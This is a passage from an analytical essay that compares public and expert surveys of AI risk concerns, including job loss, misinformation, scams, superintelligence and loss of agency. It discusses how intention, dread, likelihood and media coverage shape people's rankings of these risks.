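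People who worried about one AI harm also tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between concerns. If every pair of the 16 concerns correlated at exactly 0.48, a single component would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 51 percent of the variance, close to the roughly 50 percent that the survey found. Much of the difference between respondents is therefore in their general worry about AI, rather than in particular fears such as job loss or deepfakes.

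About half the participants read only a sentence on each concern, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Vivid detail alone apparently does little to raise concern, although three-quarters of the participants said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI and may have had settled views.

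The results for the slow harms are mixed. Job loss ranked fourth and ceding control seventh, both above superintelligence. Counting the high placements would predict the opposite order for job loss and ceding control. Ceding control was defined as a gradual process in which AI takes over more and more functions, so it closely matches loss of agency. The list had no item for people losing the ability to check what is true, and it covered epistemic decline only in its deliberate form, as misinformation.

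### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report in full the three experiments in which people were more concerned about immediate AI risks than about existential ones. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

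In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated the existential risks, immediate risks and benefits of AI. They considered AI less capable of causing existential harms than immediate ones, and thought existential harms less likely in the next ten years. But they thought the two would have about equal impact if they occurred.

The equal ratings for impact are odd, since human extinction would be far worse than biased decisions. A ten-point scale leaves little room above a harm that already gets an 8. People may also struggle to feel much more strongly about a very large disaster than a smaller one, as in the experiments where fear hardly rose between 100 and 1,000 deaths.

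University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents the result as people fearing for their jobs more than for their survival. That goes beyond what the published article measured, which was participants' judgments of what AI could do, how likely it was and how much it would matter. Someone can think a disaster unlikely and still fear it. The results do show that participants thought present harms more probable, which would be a good reason to worry about them more.

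The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing such harms, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, they seemed to lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third experiment found no such effect. Campaigners who warn about superintelligence are therefore unlikely to make individual readers care less about job loss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these results do not show whether such warnings affect which problems governments and funders address.

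### How Germans rated 71 statements about AI

For most people, "AI takes away human control" is an abstract idea. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about more specific things AI might do within ten years, such as write news or decide who gets a loan. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on how likely each was to come true and how risky it was for them personally. The table shows some of the average ratings, where −100 means very unlikely or very low risk and 100 means very likely or very high risk.

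| Statement | Risk | Expected to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68 | 68 |
| AI supervises our private life | 67 | 56 |
| AI determines warfare | 66 | 24 |
| AI administers justice | 65 | −29 |
| AI makes political decisions | 63 | −17 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | 57 | 18 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 49 | 46 |
| AI destroys humanity | 42 | −20 |
| AI makes society lazy | 38 | 27 |
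| AI threatens my professional future | 15 | −18 |

Crime and surveillance ranked first and second, as the intention prediction implies, and warfare ranked third, which fits both the intention and dread predictions. The next two, AI administering justice and AI making political decisions, fit neither prediction well. Both could happen without anyone intending harm, and neither statement mentions deaths. Yet people rated both as riskier than the destruction of humanity.

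These are forms of loss of agency, which can therefore cause strong concern when people see its end state. The wording probably matters a great deal, because "AI makes political decisions" describes a completed transfer of power that readers can picture immediately. The housing benefit office reached a similar point through sorting, drafting and signing without reading, and a respondent would have had much less to object to at each step. The survey cannot show how people would rate those steps.

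The risk ratings are also hard to interpret. The destruction of humanity would be a great personal risk to anyone alive at the time, so participants who rated it low probably took its low likelihood into account. Others may have rated only how bad it would be. Each person answered many short questions quickly, so the averages reflect first impressions more than careful judgements.

### Slow harms in open-ended answers

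A list of concerns can leave out what worries people most. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57 percent of US adults rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. They then explained the main reason in their own words, and the most common reasons were:

- AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically (27 percent).
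- AI makes accurate information harder to find or recognise (18 percent).
- People may be unable to control AI (17 percent).
- People will use AI for crime and other harmful purposes (11 percent).

The first answer describes a slow harm that nobody intends. More than twice as many people gave this answer as mentioned harmful use, although the intention prediction would suggest the opposite. One teacher, for instance, feared that AI was slowly taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving. The Clearer Thinking survey had no item for this worry, so it could not have appeared among the top concerns.

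Pew's categories are broad, which increases the number of answers in each. The one for human abilities covers creativity, laziness and friendship as well as critical thinking. The percentages also apply only to people who considered the risks high, so the 27 percent amount to about 15 percent of all adults (0.57 × 0.27). Even so, these respondents named the harm unprompted, so their answers are better evidence of everyday concern than a high rating on a list. The worry also extends beyond those who named it, since about half of US adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively (Pew Research Center, 2025).

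The German survey by Brauner and colleagues offers similar evidence for loss of agency. When asked to choose the main goal of AI governance, 45 percent of participants chose human control and supervision. The next most common choice was transparency, at 13 percent. Protecting jobs and preventing crime were not among the choices, so the answers do not show that control mattered more to participants than either of those.

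### Worry about jobs in 2026

Polls from 2026 show that many people worry about job loss. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans feared job losses from AI. In October, an index based on more than 7,300 adults put overall sentiment about AI at 42 out of 100, which is slightly negative. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that respondents expected AI to increase economic growth but not jobs.

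Fewer people worry about losing their own job than expect the total number of jobs to fall. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. In McClain and Park's survey, 71 percent of adults expected fewer jobs overall. The questions differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people see job loss mainly as something that will happen to others.

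Concern can rise before the evidence of harm is clear. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) describes growing worry among Americans that people who want work cannot find it, although AI may not be taking jobs yet. A question about finding work matches the slow harm better than one about layoffs, because it concerns people like the job seekers who would have filled the insurance office's vacancies. But people may also have been thinking of interest rates, tariffs or a relative's unsuccessful applications, so the poll does not show how much of the worry is about AI.

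The polls contradict a strong version of Gilbert's account, in which threats cause little alarm unless they involve a malicious agent or an abrupt change. But the polls do not show that gradual job loss is what worries people. Someone who fears "job loss from AI" may be picturing a mass layoff, and no major poll seems to have asked separately about vacancies that employers never fill.

### The lay order and the experts' order

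If perceived risk depends on qualities such as intention, experts who focus on expected damage might rank AI risks differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 AI risks, part of a project by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, about the same time as the Clearer Thinking survey.

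Each expert chose up to three risks that most concerned them for the next five years. The table matches the five most common choices with the closest items in the Clearer Thinking survey.

| Experts' category | Experts choosing it | Closest lay concern | Lay rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Autonomous weapons | 6 |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | Concentration of power | 5 |
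| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% | Misinformation; authoritarian control | 1 and 3 |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | Misinformation | 1 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Superintelligence | 13 |

If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have picked each one. The experts therefore agreed only modestly on which risks mattered most. Both groups ranked misinformation high, but the experts gave more weight to weapons and dangerous capabilities. Scams ranked second on the lay list but were not among the experts' top five. This looks like the reverse of the old nuclear power result, because here the experts stressed possible disasters.

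The categories do not match exactly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines dangerous capabilities to include deception and hacking skills that fall well short of superintelligence. It defines loss of consensus reality mainly as personalised misinformation that leaves people in separate "filter bubbles", which is only one cause of epistemic decline.

The experts were also specialists in AI risk, and those who agree to answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. By contrast, the 119 academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) rated the 71 statements as less risky and more beneficial than 1,110 members of the public did, and thought the developments more likely. Because expert groups differ this much, there is no single expert opinion to compare with the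 public's.

The experts ranked overreliance and unsafe use, the category that best fits a person who gradually stops checking an assistant's answers, eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. When choosing top concerns, every expert could pick from all 24 risks, including those outside their own field, where a familiar example might have influenced them. The severity scale also may not have captured everything they worried about.

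The scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not the loss of a skill. Its highest level began at more than one million deaths or $100 billion of damage. If two million people each miss out on a job paying $50,000 a year, they lose $100 billion in wages every year. But the scale's label for financial damage of this size was "economic collapse", which is unlikely to make people think of unfilled vacancies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have found such thresholds easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social and economic changes. Expert severity ratings may therefore understate slow harms for much the same reason that the old questionnaires about death do.

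Some slow harms still scored high. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 11 percent for inequality and unemployment and 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern partly because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years". Another argued that overreliance on AI develops unnoticed and becomes very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it.

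### Judged likelihood

People may worry more about what they think will happen. On this view, superintelligence came thirteenth because most participants considered it far-fetched, and the definition they read called it a "hypothetical scenario". The Zurich results fit this view well, because existential and immediate risks differed in perceived likelihood but not in impact. Dread could still matter, since a person might find the idea of a superintelligence disaster terrifying but worry less about it because it seems unlikely.

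The German ratings fit this explanation less well. Across all 71 statements, the correlation between how likely people thought a development was and how risky they found it was 0.15, which is not statistically significant. The full list is a somewhat imperfect test of the explanation, because it includes developments that are likely and pleasant, such as AI helping people with their tasks. Among the twenty statements that participants viewed most negatively, the correlation was higher but still weak, at about 0.29. For example, participants thought AI judges were unlikely but very risky.

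Researchers can separate the explanations only if they measure likelihood and impact for each specific harm. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports both ratings for 18 risk scenarios from 120 AI experts and 400 US voters. A study of the slow harms would also need separate ratings of intention and dread. Intention would be the better explanation if people were more concerned about deliberate misinformation than about accidental misinformation they thought equally likely and damaging.

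### Personal stakes and media coverage

Scams might rank high because people feel personally at risk, since almost anyone can imagine getting a call from a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. But personal risk does not explain most concern about AI. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55 percent of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives, while only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society.

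The same difference appears in the German ratings, where the destruction of many jobs scored 49 for risk and a threat to the respondent's own professional future scored only 15. The second score is low partly because 22.5 percent of participants had retired. Personal stakes probably explain which people worry about job loss, such as young people looking for a first job, better than they explain why the public as a whole ranks it high.

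News coverage can make a risk seem more common or more deadly than the evidence suggests. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its report on the expert survey with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", although the experts' definition of catastrophe also included financial losses with no deaths. The full definition appeared further down, so readers who stopped at the first paragraph would have seen a much more frightening result than the experts gave.

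Fiction may have a similar influence. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a notable share of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But superintelligence ranked only thirteenth, which suggests that frightening stories don't determine what people fear most. Deepfakes and scams also get plenty of coverage, and unlike a robot uprising, they have real victims. The Zurich experiments show that five headlines can change beliefs slightly, but they provide little evidence about the effect of several years of news.

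Coverage may also explain why the surveys are already dated. In October 2025, the Clearer Thinking survey found no link between political views and overall concern. In September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The questions differed, so the partisan gap may not be entirely new. But if concern has become partisan, people's views of job loss or superintelligence may increasingly follow their party's, regardless of the qualities of those harms.

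### Saying and doing

Respondents can give all 16 concerns the top rating of 4 without making any trade-offs, so the ratings show what bothers people but not what they would give up to prevent it. For example, someone who worries about losing critical thinking may still ask an assistant to summarise an article.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Citing tests of messages on 1,063 people, they argue that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health.

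If they are right, job loss has an advantage that the dread dimension doesn't measure, because workers can easily connect it with rent, a career or a child's prospects. Loss of agency would need a similar connection, perhaps through a refused benefit claim. But people's responses in a message test may not predict whether they attend a meeting or change their vote months later.

Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action by giving participants in their experiments a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, although their published article concentrates on capability, likelihood and impact. A similar study of slow harms could pay every participant a small bonus and let them keep it or divide it between campaigns against scams, job loss, benefit decisions that nobody reads, and superintelligence. Participants who rated all four as extremely concerning would then have to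 decide how much, if any, to give to each campaign.
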